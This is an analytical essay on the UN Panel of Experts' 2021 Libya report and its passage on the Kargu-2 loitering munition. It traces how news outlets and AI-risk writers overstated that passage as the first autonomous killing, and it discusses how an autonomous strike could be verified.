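# The Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an example of lethal autonomy in AI-risk writing

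## What the UN report says about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives at a target and explodes. In March 2021, investigators for the UN Security Council classed it among "lethal autonomous weapons systems", weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, in their *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have widely cited the passage as the first use of a killer robot. The investigators did not write that a Kargu-2 chose a target on its own, or that one killed anybody. The passage consists of a few sentences in paragraphs 63 and 64 of the 548-page report, and the later dispute is about individual words in them.

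### The war around Tripoli and the Panel's task

On 4 April 2019 armed groups loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). By the end of the year the fighting had reached a stalemate. Haftar's forces held the access routes to the capital and dominated the air over most of the country, while the GNA kept Tripoli and Misrata. Turkey signed a military agreement with the GNA on 27 November 2019 and then sent frigates, air defences, artillery, drones and advisers. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. GNA forces regained the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

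Turkey's shipments broke a UN arms embargo dating from 2011, and so did the weapons that Russia and the United Arab Emirates sent to the other side. The Panel's job is to trace who supplied which weapons to whom, and by what route, in breach of the embargo. It mentions the Kargu-2 under the heading "Impact on conflict dynamics", while illustrating how foreign arms had changed the course of the war. There the Panel was describing a campaign of several months, not investigating a drone strike.

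### Loitering munitions, autonomous weapons and the two modes

A loitering munition flies over an area until a person chooses a target or the weapon's sensors detect one, and then crashes into it. Researchers at Utrecht University noted in an article on the Libyan case that such weapons date back to the 1980s. Whether they count as autonomous weapons depends on the definition, and states have not agreed on one. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the law of war, reprints an August 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so that the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place. The Dutch government's 2017 definition adds the condition that no human can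 stop the attack once it is under way.

The Kargu-2 has a manual mode, in which an operator controls it, and an autonomous mode, which sources describe differently. STM advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and persons. According to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*, the company says the drones can select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* describes a more limited autonomy, in which the operator designates the target beforehand and the drone handles the pursuit and the dive. The data link stays open so that the operator can call off the attack or make the drone destroy itself. Automation means that the operator doesn't have to be a skilled pilot and that the drone can continue its attack if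 its radio link is jammed in the last seconds before impact.

A Kargu-2 in autonomous mode meets the ICRC's description if The Standard's account is correct, but it meets neither definition if Theatrum Belli is right that a person picks the target and can still abort. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya.

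### Which weapons attacked the convoys

Paragraph 63 covers events from the announcement of Peace Storm to the breakout from Tripoli, which Turkish-made howitzers and rocket launchers supported. The Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged". It gave the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", used "such as" to introduce the Kargu-2 as an example, and closed the list with "and other loitering munitions".

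The unmanned combat aerial vehicles were Turkish aircraft, mainly the Bayraktar TB2, which the GNA had been using for strikes since before the offensive. Because of the "or", the sentence would still be true if these aircraft had made every attack on the convoys. Paragraph 64 weakens that reading, because it describes "continual harassment" of retreating units by the combat aircraft *and* the autonomous weapons. The Panel therefore did hold that autonomous weapons took part, but it did not name the Kargu-2 again.

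The closing words of the list are also ambiguous. They may mean that all the loitering munitions were autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, or they may add a separate group of attackers. The UN's Russian translation (United Nations, 2021) separates the other loitering munitions from the autonomous weapons, while its Chinese translation (United Nations, 2021) counts them as autonomous weapons. On either reading, several models were involved. According to Crino and Dreby, in *Drone Losses Impact Turkey’s Fighting in Libya*, both sides used loitering munitions in April 2020. The Panel's tables list two models besides the Kargu-2 that month: an Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar, among the transfers to the GNA, and a Warmate whose supplier and user the Panel could not identify. A loitering munition strike in spring 2020 was therefore not necessarily carried out by a Kargu-2.

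Calling the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system also doesn't establish that any particular attack was autonomous. The Panel's table of arms transfers lists the drone only as a "loitering munition". Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that some people call all loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons systems and others never do. The Panel seems to have used the term for a type of hardware, but under the ICRC's description it applies to a way of functioning, so a Kargu-2 under manual control would not qualify.

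### Capability and use

The Panel then wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

This describes a setting in which the weapon does not require a link, but it may still have one, as in Theatrum Belli's account of the Kargu-2. The Panel gave no instance of a munition without a link selecting and hitting something, and identified no convoy, place or time for such an attack. It also did not specify the "targets", which could be trucks, air-defence vehicles or people.

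There is a case for reading more into it. With a fire-and-forget missile, someone designates the target before launch. A weapon that also "finds" has to search, and if the Panel chose the word with care, it believed that these munitions could do so. It also wrote in the past tense, directly after describing attacks, which suggests that it had the weapons actually in use in mind. And the battlefield was full of jamming, so a munition that could do without radio had an obvious attraction. (The jamming in the following sentence, though, is by a Turkish system against Haftar's drones.)

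In an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn said the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. McDonald replied in the same article that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was"; NPR (2021) also reported his objection. McDonald's argument is stronger. Kallenborn's guess about what happened is reasonable, but he inferred it from how the weapons had been programmed, and the Panel reported no attack that would confirm it.

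The phrase "remotely engaged" is weak evidence that a human controlled the munitions. Engaging a target remotely usually means that a distant operator does it over a data link, which does not fit well with a munition that needs no link. But in the next two paragraphs the Panel also used "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" to describe the campaign in general, so by "remotely" it may have meant only that no pilot was aboard. Neither "remotely" nor "find" proves whether a human steered the munitions.

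Two translations of the report go further than the English text. The French version (United Nations, 2021) states that the weapons were actually in automatic homing mode, and the Russian version also describes autonomous guidance as having been used. The Chinese and Spanish versions keep the word "capability". Because the report was originally written in English, the French and Russian wordings are not extra evidence, but they show how easily a careful reader can mistake a capability for its use.

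### Who suffered the casualties

The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 were almost certainly losses of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, though many readers, including The Verge's reporter, took them to be dead soldiers. The Panel had just called the combat aircraft and autonomous weapons a highly effective combination against the Pantsir, a Russian-made system that the Emirates had supplied to Haftar. It went on: "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". In that role, a Pantsir switches off its radar and tracks aircraft with cameras, which the crews were doing to try to avoid GNA jamming. The next sentence begins with the Pantsir threat "negated", which also supports this reading.

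Reports from the time are consistent with reading the sentence as one about equipment. According to Defense Mirror's *Libyan Military Destroys Haftar Forces’ Pantsir Air Defense Systems, Wing Loong Drones*, the GNA's military claimed to have destroyed two Pantsirs within two days, at least one of them in an air strike on the al-Watiya airbase. Three of the four translators also read the sentence this way: the Russian has damaged systems, the Chinese has heavy losses of "that system", and the Spanish has casualties among "those missiles". The French translator for the United Nations instead wrote that Haftar's forces lost a great number of fighters, and then had to mention the systems again to make sense of the cameras. The French text therefore describes deaths that the original does not.

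The Panel attributed the destruction of the Pantsir systems to combat aircraft and autonomous weapons together, without singling out the Kargu-2. Crews may well have died in the Pantsirs, but the Panel reported no such deaths.

### When, and on what evidence

The UN report gives no date for the attacks. It describes them as happening "subsequently", after the breakout from Tripoli, in an offensive that began on 27 March 2020. Utrecht University researchers, like many others, placed the incident in March, but that leaves only four days for the offensive to start, the front to break and the retreat to begin. The attacks more likely happened between April and early June, when Haftar's forces withdrew from the west.

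The Panel listed the Kargu-2 transfer under 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible. The column is headed "Date identified", so the weapon may have arrived and flown some time earlier, and the date does not show when the attacks happened. The Panel listed the transfer of the Sakarya rocket launcher under 18 July, for example, although the launcher had already supported the breakout from Tripoli.

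In the same table, a remark giving a confidence level above 80 per cent, based on wreckage imagery, applies to the Anka, a larger Turkish drone. It is easy to misread as applying to the Kargu-2, but the order of the rows in the United Nations French version makes clear that it belongs to the Anka. The Kargu-2's entry has no remark and refers only to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the weapon. The Panel says such infographics give the details and evidence of embargo violations, and here the violation is the transfer. The mention of annex 30 in paragraph 63, like the references after the howitzer and the rocket launcher, points the reader to a page about a piece of hardware.

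The report gives no footnote for its sentence on the hunted convoys or the one on programming. It cites a "confidential source" for the claim about jamming that follows them. The only other note is on the heading of the whole part, and it lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published policy analyses, the Panel's own continuing analysis and social media commentary. The Panel said that it relied on corroborated evidence and kept to the highest standard of proof it could achieve while the pandemic restricted travel. It may have had a good source for the claim about programming, but readers cannot tell which of the listed sources that was. Turkey did not give the Panel detailed answers about its arms supplies.

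The UN report gives no account of a Kargu-2 strike comparable to its accounts of other attacks. For the attack on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020, the Panel annexed a technical report by Libyan military engineers, who had collected fragments at the site and matched them to a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7 missile. For the explosions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, it acknowledged that its images were too unclear to identify the munitions. Even fragments of a Kargu-2 would not show whether it had been operating autonomously, since, as Kallenborn observed, the drone looks exactly the same in autonomous and manual use. To establish the mode, an investigator would need the drone's logs or the word of the people who launched it.

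No later statement in which the Panel or one of its members clarifies the passage has come to light. A second corrigendum to the report, which the UN Panel of Experts on Libya issued on 18 May 2021, replaces the row for Italy in a table of correspondence and does not touch paragraphs 63 and 64. Anyone who cites those paragraphs as a case of lethal autonomy therefore has five caveats to carry over:

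1. Weapon: the Panel named the Kargu-2 as one example of a class, offered combat aircraft as the alternative, and attributed no particular attack to a Kargu-2.
2. Mode: it described how someone had programmed the weapons, and reported no strike in which a munition chose its own target.
3. Result: it did not report that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone, and the "casualties" were Pantsir systems.
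4. Date: it gave none for the attacks. The offensive began on 27 March 2020, and 27 May is when the transfer came to notice.
5. Evidence: it cited no specific source for the attacks or the programming, only a general list for that part of the report.

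## How the news coverage of 2021 reported the passage

The Panel's report came out in March 2021, but its short description of the Kargu-2 went unnoticed until late May, according to Trimble's Aviation Week article *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*. The journalist David Hambling then wrote about it in New Scientist, and Zachary Kallenborn did so in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Both hedged their claims, and New Scientist's headline was "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". In The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, James Vincent credited the New Scientist article itself with equal care about whether the drones had acted autonomously and whether anyone had died.

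Kallenborn answered the title question of *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021) with "Quite possibly", and according to the summary under the title, the Kargu-2 "may have been used" against retreating soldiers. "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", he wrote, it would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on artificial intelligence. The Panel had reported neither a death nor an autonomous attack.

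### Headlines and articles

General news outlets took up the story over the following week. NPR's headline differed the most from its article. Two member stations, Connecticut Public and KPBS, still carry the story under a headline that cites the UN for the use in combat of a military drone "With A Mind Of Its Own", but both web addresses contain the words "first battlefield killing". News sites usually generate the address from the headline, so an earlier headline probably made that claim. In the article, the reporter Joe Hernandez wrote that the UN report "does not say explicitly that the LAWS killed anyone", and he included Jack McDonald's point that the drone's operating mode was unclear. But he also inaccurately described a campaign of several months as a "March 2020 skirmish", and he explained "fire, forget and find" as a weapon's ability to guide itself to its target, omitting that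 the weapon also finds the target.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* hedged in its headline, but its opening sentence said flatly that a drone that can select its own targets "attacked soldiers". It then added "if confirmed". Axios also shortened the Panel's phrase "hunted down and remotely engaged" to "hunted down and ... engaged", which removed the sentence's only hint of an operator, though a weak one. It said it was unclear whether anyone had been killed, but added that the UN experts implied so.

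*An Autonomous Weaponized Drone "Hunted Down" Humans Without Command For First Time* (Felton 2021), published by IFLScience, stated the claim as fact in its headline but hedged it with "may have" in its first sentence. Felton recognised that the "significant casualties" were Pantsir air-defence systems, which most reporters missed. But a few lines earlier he had written that the drones proved effective "against human targets", and supported this with a quotation that ended at "a highly effective combination", leaving out the Panel's next words, which were about defeating the Pantsir.

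The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* kept "may have" in both headline and text. Its full headline continues "without being instructed to", which is a worse description than "autonomously" because it suggests a machine acting on its own initiative. The Panel wrote that someone had programmed the weapons to attack. Business Insider went further, writing of a "rogue killer drone" in a headline that WikiLeaks shared on Twitter and The EurAsian Times reproduced.

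The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was the most careful of the five. It noted that the Panel did not say whether there were any casualties, and it gave considerable space to experts who disagreed with each other. Even so, it reported as the Panel's finding that a Kargu-2 was in use as soldiers tried to flee.

The table shows whether the text of each article, excluding headlines, kept each of the five caveats. "Kept" means that a reader of the whole article would learn of the caveat. For the date, it means that the article dated the attack no more precisely than the Panel did.

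| Outlet | Weapon | Mode | Result | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | dropped | partly | partly | kept | dropped |
| NPR | partly | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| The New York Times | partly | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| The Independent | partly | partly | kept | kept | dropped |
| Felton (IFLScience) | partly | partly | kept | dropped | dropped |

Articles marked "partly" under "Weapon" quoted the Panel's "or", which showed readers that combat aircraft might have made the attacks, but treated the Kargu-2 as the attacker in their own words. None of the five mentioned that the Panel gave no specific source for the attacks or the programming. Trimble looked for a source and reported that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential one, but that footnote belongs to the next sentence of the UN report, which is about jamming.

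CNET did more damage by altering a quotation. The version reproduced in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* quotes the Panel as writing "hunted down and remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems", but omits "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the" before "lethal". The omission is unmarked, so a reader who trusted the quotation would conclude that the Panel had blamed autonomous weapons alone. By 7 June, Dettmer (2021) was reporting in *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells* that the Panel had found that Kargu-2s launched "swarm attacks", the first successful attack by drones with AI. The Panel's two paragraphs don't mention a swarm or say that the attack was the first of its kind.

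### The Verge's correction

On 3 June Vincent pointed out in The Verge that the UN Panel's text had not said outright that autonomous robots killed people, and that it was unclear whether the attacks had taken place without a data link. He cited headlines that left out New Scientist's caution, such as "For the First Time, Drones Autonomously Attacked Humans". He also relayed a tweet in which McDonald noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

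Vincent also made a mistake. He wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drones' harassment, joining two sentences of paragraph 64 and leaving out the words about the Pantsir between them. Gizmodo made a similar mistake, writing that the battle had resulted in "significant casualties". Vincent's mistake matters more because he was writing a correction. His readers would come away doubting that the drones were autonomous but believing that they had helped to cause heavy losses among soldiers, which the Panel did not report. Rešlová's teaching case reprints the error not far below the UN paragraph that disproves it.

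### What the experts disagreed about

Kallenborn's position was narrower than many of the stories that cited him. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction*, he took it as known that the Kargu-2 could attack people autonomously. For him the only real question was whether an operator had decided to use it that way. He granted that Libya was not a "particularly spectacular or even clear example", but welcomed the attention if it led to a serious discussion of the risks. (The university was less careful, and opened its article with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers".)

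He was a little too confident about the drone's capability, since the evidence for it came largely from the manufacturer, STM. He put it better in *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, an October 2021 Brookings article, where he wrote that if STM's claims were correct, the drone could classify objects by machine learning, and that this was plausible because simple autonomy is not hard to build. He also called comparisons with the Terminator "nonsense" and events in Libya "murky". But in the same passage he wrote that the UN had reported that a Kargu-2 "autonomously" hunted down soldiers, an adverb he added to the Panel's account.

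Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, didn't see why the story had gained so much attention. Loitering munitions had been used in combat for some time, and several manufacturers already claimed that theirs could act autonomously. What seemed new to her was that the Panel had called such munitions lethal autonomous weapons systems. She told The New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it or what effect it had. She said Libya was "not really" a groundbreaking moment. Her main example on Twitter was Nagorno-Karabakh. If she meant the war of autumn 2020, it came after the Libyan offensive, so it isn't evidence of earlier use. The Israeli Harpy, a 1980s design that homes in on radar by itself, is a better example.

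Both accepted that the report did not say which mode the drone was operating in, so they disagreed mainly about what would count as new. Kallenborn distinguished the Kargu-2 from the Harpy, which attacks radars. A child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, he argued, but software that recognises targets in camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. This is a good reason to treat the Kargu-2 as a different kind of weapon, but it does not make the Libyan attacks the first of their kind, because nobody has shown that such software chose a target there.

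Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, thought the evidence could not settle whether the drones were killer robots. He set out two possibilities in UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, which Defense One (2021) also published. If the drones could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by details such as faces, as STM claimed, they would fall within most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked on to a target and tracked it by camera, they would be closer to heat-seeking missiles. He called them "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons, either", because he guessed that they could recognise moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities, adapt their tactics or apply the law of war.

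He sets a high bar for true autonomy. Under the ICRC's description, a drone that found and struck a truck by itself would qualify as autonomous without any understanding of tactics or law. He also wrote as if the Panel had reported a Kargu-2 strike on a particular column, which it had not. But neither point affects his practical advice. He expects more weapons to fall between automatic and autonomous, and says states should not wait for a perfect definition before dealing with them.

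In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), written for the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war, Hitoshi Nasu called the debate over a first death "misguided" from a humanitarian perspective. Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, asked instead whether anyone could use such a drone lawfully. A commander can avoid most of the danger to civilians by sending it only where there are none. It is harder to protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, as the law requires, because a camera may not recognise them. An unconscious man can look like any other soldier, and a sensor that detects weapons would wrongly classify someone unable to drop his rifle as a fighter. Nasu argued that a commander who launches a drone knowing that it cannot spare such people may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which is illegal.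 The commander is accountable whether the drone is in autonomous or manual mode. Nasu did not claim that this happened in Libya, and he opposed a comprehensive treaty ban.

### The Turkish denials

STM did not respond to the New York Times, but its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, answered the reports in Nikkei Asia. According to The EurAsian Times, he said that an operator has to press a button for the drone to attack and can cancel the attack at any time before that. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. He said of the technology, "We are not there yet."

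İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied an autonomous attack, but conceded in *Demir Denies UN Report*, published by the Turkish defence site TurDef, that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". TurDef's *Western Media Targets STM's Kargu-2* treated the coverage as a campaign against the drone. The most informative account came from unnamed Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya multiple times, and said that the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

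Demir, Güleryüz and the military sources all said that a person was in charge of the strike, but they disagreed about navigation. Demir said that a human controlled that too, while the others described it as autonomous. All had reason to deny the story, since STM was hoping for exports and the Panel had held Turkey responsible for breaching the arms embargo. The admission that Kargu-2s were used in Libya is more credible than the denial, because it did not help Turkey. Demir's assurance also covered only how the Turkish Armed Forces authorise a strike, which would not apply to a launch by GNA fighters.

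STM had also described the drone differently when selling it. The Standard reported the company's claim of autonomous target selection, and according to Dettmer, STM told Turkish media in 2020 that the drone had facial recognition for identifying individuals. On its product page, *KARGU*, STM now says that the operator fully performs the strike. Yet in May 2026 STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus had hit targets with live warheads in a military exercise, and Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The 2026 swarm exercise proves nothing about a drone in 2020, but STM's statements show how readily it switches between describing the Kargu as autonomous and as operator-controlled.

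The denial may have been true and the advertising false, but STM's word is weak evidence either way. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, cite analysts who consider most target-recognition software rudimentary, able to identify tanks and radar installations reliably but not to tell soldiers from civilians. Holland Michel considered a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence roughly as credible as a denial from someone with an autonomous weapon to hide.

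### How an investigator could establish the mode

In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), Watts and Bode collected public information on 24 loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, but warned that they could not claim to know whether anyone had used the autonomous features in the field. Wreckage would not necessarily show this either. Kallenborn, by then a drone warfare researcher at King's College London, explained in 2025 that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that an operator can also fly.

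Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggested two tests of the hardware. A drone that cannot receive remote commands almost certainly operated by itself, and a drone without a specialised AI chip probably could not have. Finding such a chip is inconclusive, because a drone may use one for guidance while a human picks the target. Neither test would help much with the Kargu-2, which has a radio link for manual control and, if STM is right, the computing power for image recognition. Flight logs and video would be more useful, but they may be encrypted, and a loitering munition destroys itself when it works as intended. Kallenborn therefore also suggested looking for evidence outside the drone, in intercepted orders, reactions too fast for a human, and attacks by more drones than the available operators could fly.

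Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on disarmament, proposed a recording scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). Each side would film the operator's screen and hands during every attack and store the commands, while the weapon kept its own record. Inspectors would at first receive only a hash of each recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Months later they could ask for the recordings and check them against the codes. A weapon that destroys itself would have to send its data to the control station before impact. The method can show that a human was in control, but states must agree to it beforehand, and nobody had done so in Libya.

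The remaining sources of evidence are whatever the ground control units recorded and the people who used them. Testimony can be informative. For example, New Scientist's 2026 report on a Ukrainian test, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), was based on a manufacturer's account. For Libya, the nearest equivalent in the 2021 coverage is Al-Monitor's unnamed military sources, who said that operators made the decision to strike but provided no recording.

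## How AI-risk papers, books, talks and testimony use the example

Researchers and campaigners who warn about AI began citing the Libyan attacks in June 2021, within weeks of the first news stories, although nobody had shown which mode the drones were in. Most of them argue that a weapon has already chosen and attacked its own targets in war, so the danger is no longer hypothetical and governments urgently need to agree on rules. They differ a good deal in how firmly they claim that the weapon chose its own targets, and others reach the same conclusion without mentioning Libya.

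### Academic papers and textbooks

The most careful academic use of the example is in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), Whittlestone and Clarke's chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance. They wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "may recently have been used in combat for the first time" and quoted the UN passage in a note. The quotation includes the words "or" and "such as", so it keeps the Panel's caveat about which weapon was used. However, an ellipsis after "STM Kargu-2" cuts the other loitering munitions and runs two sentences together, so the Panel's description of the programming seems to apply only to the Kargu-2 rather than to the whole class of weapons.

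Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for a wide audience and hedged less. They wrote, "Fully autonomous drones were likely first used on the battlefield in Libya", and dated this to March 2020. "Likely" could mean that such drones were probably used, or that this was probably the first time. The rest of the sentence favours the second reading, because it states without qualification that "a drone operating without human oversight" hunted down the retreating forces. The Panel had not attributed this to a single drone or reported that human oversight was absent. They cited the UN report itself, so a reader would assume that the Panel had found both. Their next paragraph cites Kallenborn's Brookings article, which had called events in Libya "murky", but for a different point.

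*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), written as a textbook chapter, wrongly places the attack in 2021, probably because the UN report came out that year. It calls the attack one of the first documented cases of autonomous weapons "making targeting decisions without direct human control". A few sentences later it adds that Turkey's Kargu-2 "can find and attack human targets on its own", without mentioning that this is the drone from the Libyan example, so a student would count the same drone as two pieces of evidence. The chapter lists the second statement among "deployments", although it describes only a capability. The citations for that list include Bode and Watts, who had reported doubts about target-recognition software.

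### Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done more than anyone to bring the example into public debate. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt down and kill selected people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, paid for it. Some viewers dismissed the film as science fiction, but the Libyan case seemed to vindicate it.

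In June 2021 Russell and three co-authors, including the institute's Max Tegmark, published an article in IEEE Spectrum, listed by Futurism as "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned". According to Gadgets 360, they called the Kargu-2 attack the first documented use of a lethal autonomous weapon. They also wrote that a red line had been crossed and that the time for a preemptive treaty had passed. Yet the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists an August Financial Times piece by Russell whose title urges a ban on killer robots "before they become a threat". Editors usually write headlines, so the wording may not reflect a change in Russell's view.

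An undated campaign page, the Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*, goes further than any of the academic texts. It describes Libya as the first documented case "as far as we know", and cites the UN report as describing a strike by weapons with "no known humans 'in the loop'". The page presents the lack of a known operator as a finding, although the Panel did not report looking for one.

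The page also states that one of the drones "used in the attack" was shot down and recovered, and that this revealed what it could do. Paragraphs 63 and 64 of the UN report mention no such drone. The page then lists specifications, including facial recognition, which STM had advertised. They closely match those that Gadgets 360 took from the IEEE Spectrum article, so the institute was probably repeating its own campaigners' claims.

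In his spring 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell wrote that retreating fighters in Libya "were autonomously 'hunted down and remotely engaged'", placing his own adverb directly before the Panel's words, as Kallenborn had. He also argued that attacking combatants in full retreat violates the rule of military necessity. On the usual reading of the law of war, soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain lawful targets, and his objection would apply equally to a drone with a pilot.

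Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and devoted the second to AI in warfare. According to Truthout's *Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Are on the Rise*, his main point was that lethal autonomous weapons are not science fiction. Keith Scott of De Montfort University criticised the lecture in detail in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*. He calculated that Russell spoke for 74 per cent of the airtime, and accused the BBC of presenting one campaigner's view as an open discussion. He also expected Western armies to use AI mainly for supplies and for handling information.

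But Scott accepted the Libyan example. He repeated Russell's observation that "a Kargu-2 drone has already been used in Libya" as a sign that adversaries would be less scrupulous than Western forces, and cited a 2021 article by Wadhwa and Salkever instead of the UN report. The Kargu-2 probably was used in Libya, since Turkish military sources confirmed it to Al-Monitor, but this supports Scott's point only if the drone was choosing its own targets.

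When Russell gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 15 June 2023, he cited the Kargu's advertising and did not mention Libya, according to the transcript, the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). He said Turkey had advertised the drone in 2017 as capable of "autonomous hits on human targets" and had since been backing away from the claim. He also said that at talks in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador had read a prepared statement accusing the international community of slander and denying that anyone had ever claimed the drone was autonomous. Russell had brought a copy of the original advertisement from the Internet Archive.

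### Careful uses, and what the texts left out

Some campaigners and broadcasters reported the claim cautiously. Peace News' *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* referred to "claims" that loitering munitions "may have been used" autonomously in Libya, and warned that manufacturers almost certainly exaggerate the autonomy of their weapons. But it also said the Panel had stated that a Kargu-2 did the hunting. The publicity for the BBC's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, a companion programme to Russell's lectures, said only that "some think" the first autonomous strike may already have happened. The programme's guests included Ulrike Franke, who had been sceptical of the news stories. An AI newsletter, *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, credited New Scientist with the story and used the word "allegedly" in its text but not in its title.

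The table compares six texts with the UN passage, using the same standard as for the news articles. "No claim" means the text does not address the point. All six rely on the UN report.

| Text | Weapon | Mode | Result | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR (Holland Michel) | dropped | kept | no claim | kept | partly |
| Whittlestone and Clarke | kept | partly | no claim | kept | dropped |
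| Hendrycks and colleagues | dropped | dropped | no claim | dropped | dropped |
| Issues in Science and Technology (Russell) | dropped | dropped | no claim | kept | dropped |
| Future of Life Institute | dropped | dropped | no claim | kept | dropped |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | dropped | dropped | no claim | dropped | dropped |

This is an unsystematic sample of texts that discuss the example, so it gives no overall rate for writing on AI risk. Whittlestone and Clarke get "partly" for the mode because they express doubt with "may" but don't explain what is in doubt. Holland Michel gets "partly" for the evidence because he pointed out that the UN report offers "scant technical detail", but not that the Panel named no specific source.

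None of the six repeated The Verge and Gizmodo's mistake about casualties, but four went further than most 2021 news articles in what they claimed about the mode the weapons operated in. These four pointed their readers to the UN report, so the usual explanation for this kind of error, that people copy from newspapers without checking the original, doesn't fit well. The error probably came from the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Hendrycks and his co-authors define such weapons by their capability, as ones that "can identify, target, and kill without human intervention". Anyone who starts from that definition and reads that the Panel called the weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems can easily come to believe that they actually operated without human intervention in Libya.

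### Which arguments need a confirmed attack

The claim that a red line has been crossed needs the most evidence, because it requires showing that a weapon selected its target by itself and that the target was a person. The Panel described no such strike. In August 2026, five years after the IEEE Spectrum article, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross still warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" that line. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

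The two leaders nevertheless repeated their call for rules "with even greater urgency". According to Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026), they first made the call in 2023, when they asked states to agree on specific bans and restrictions by 2026. They based the urgency on growing risks, and a Red Cross official told reporters that armies already use autonomous weapons in a wider range of settings than before. Their case for urgency therefore does not depend on a first killing in Libya, and it may even be easier to argue for a ban on something that has not happened yet.

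It is too late for a preemptive treaty to keep weapons that can attack without an operator from ever being made, because Israel made one, the Harpy, decades ago. But Libya doesn't show that it is too late for a treaty to prevent the first autonomous attack on people.

Hendrycks and his co-authors used Libya to support a weaker claim, that militaries "are taking steps toward delegating life-or-death decisions to AIs". Buying a drone with an autonomous mode is arguably such a step, even if no one switches the mode on. Their main worry is that leaders who risk no soldiers' lives will face less opposition at home and go to war more readily, and this argument does not depend on Libya either. They concede that remotely piloted drones already have this effect, but say that the need for operators and the threat of jamming limit how many an army can use.

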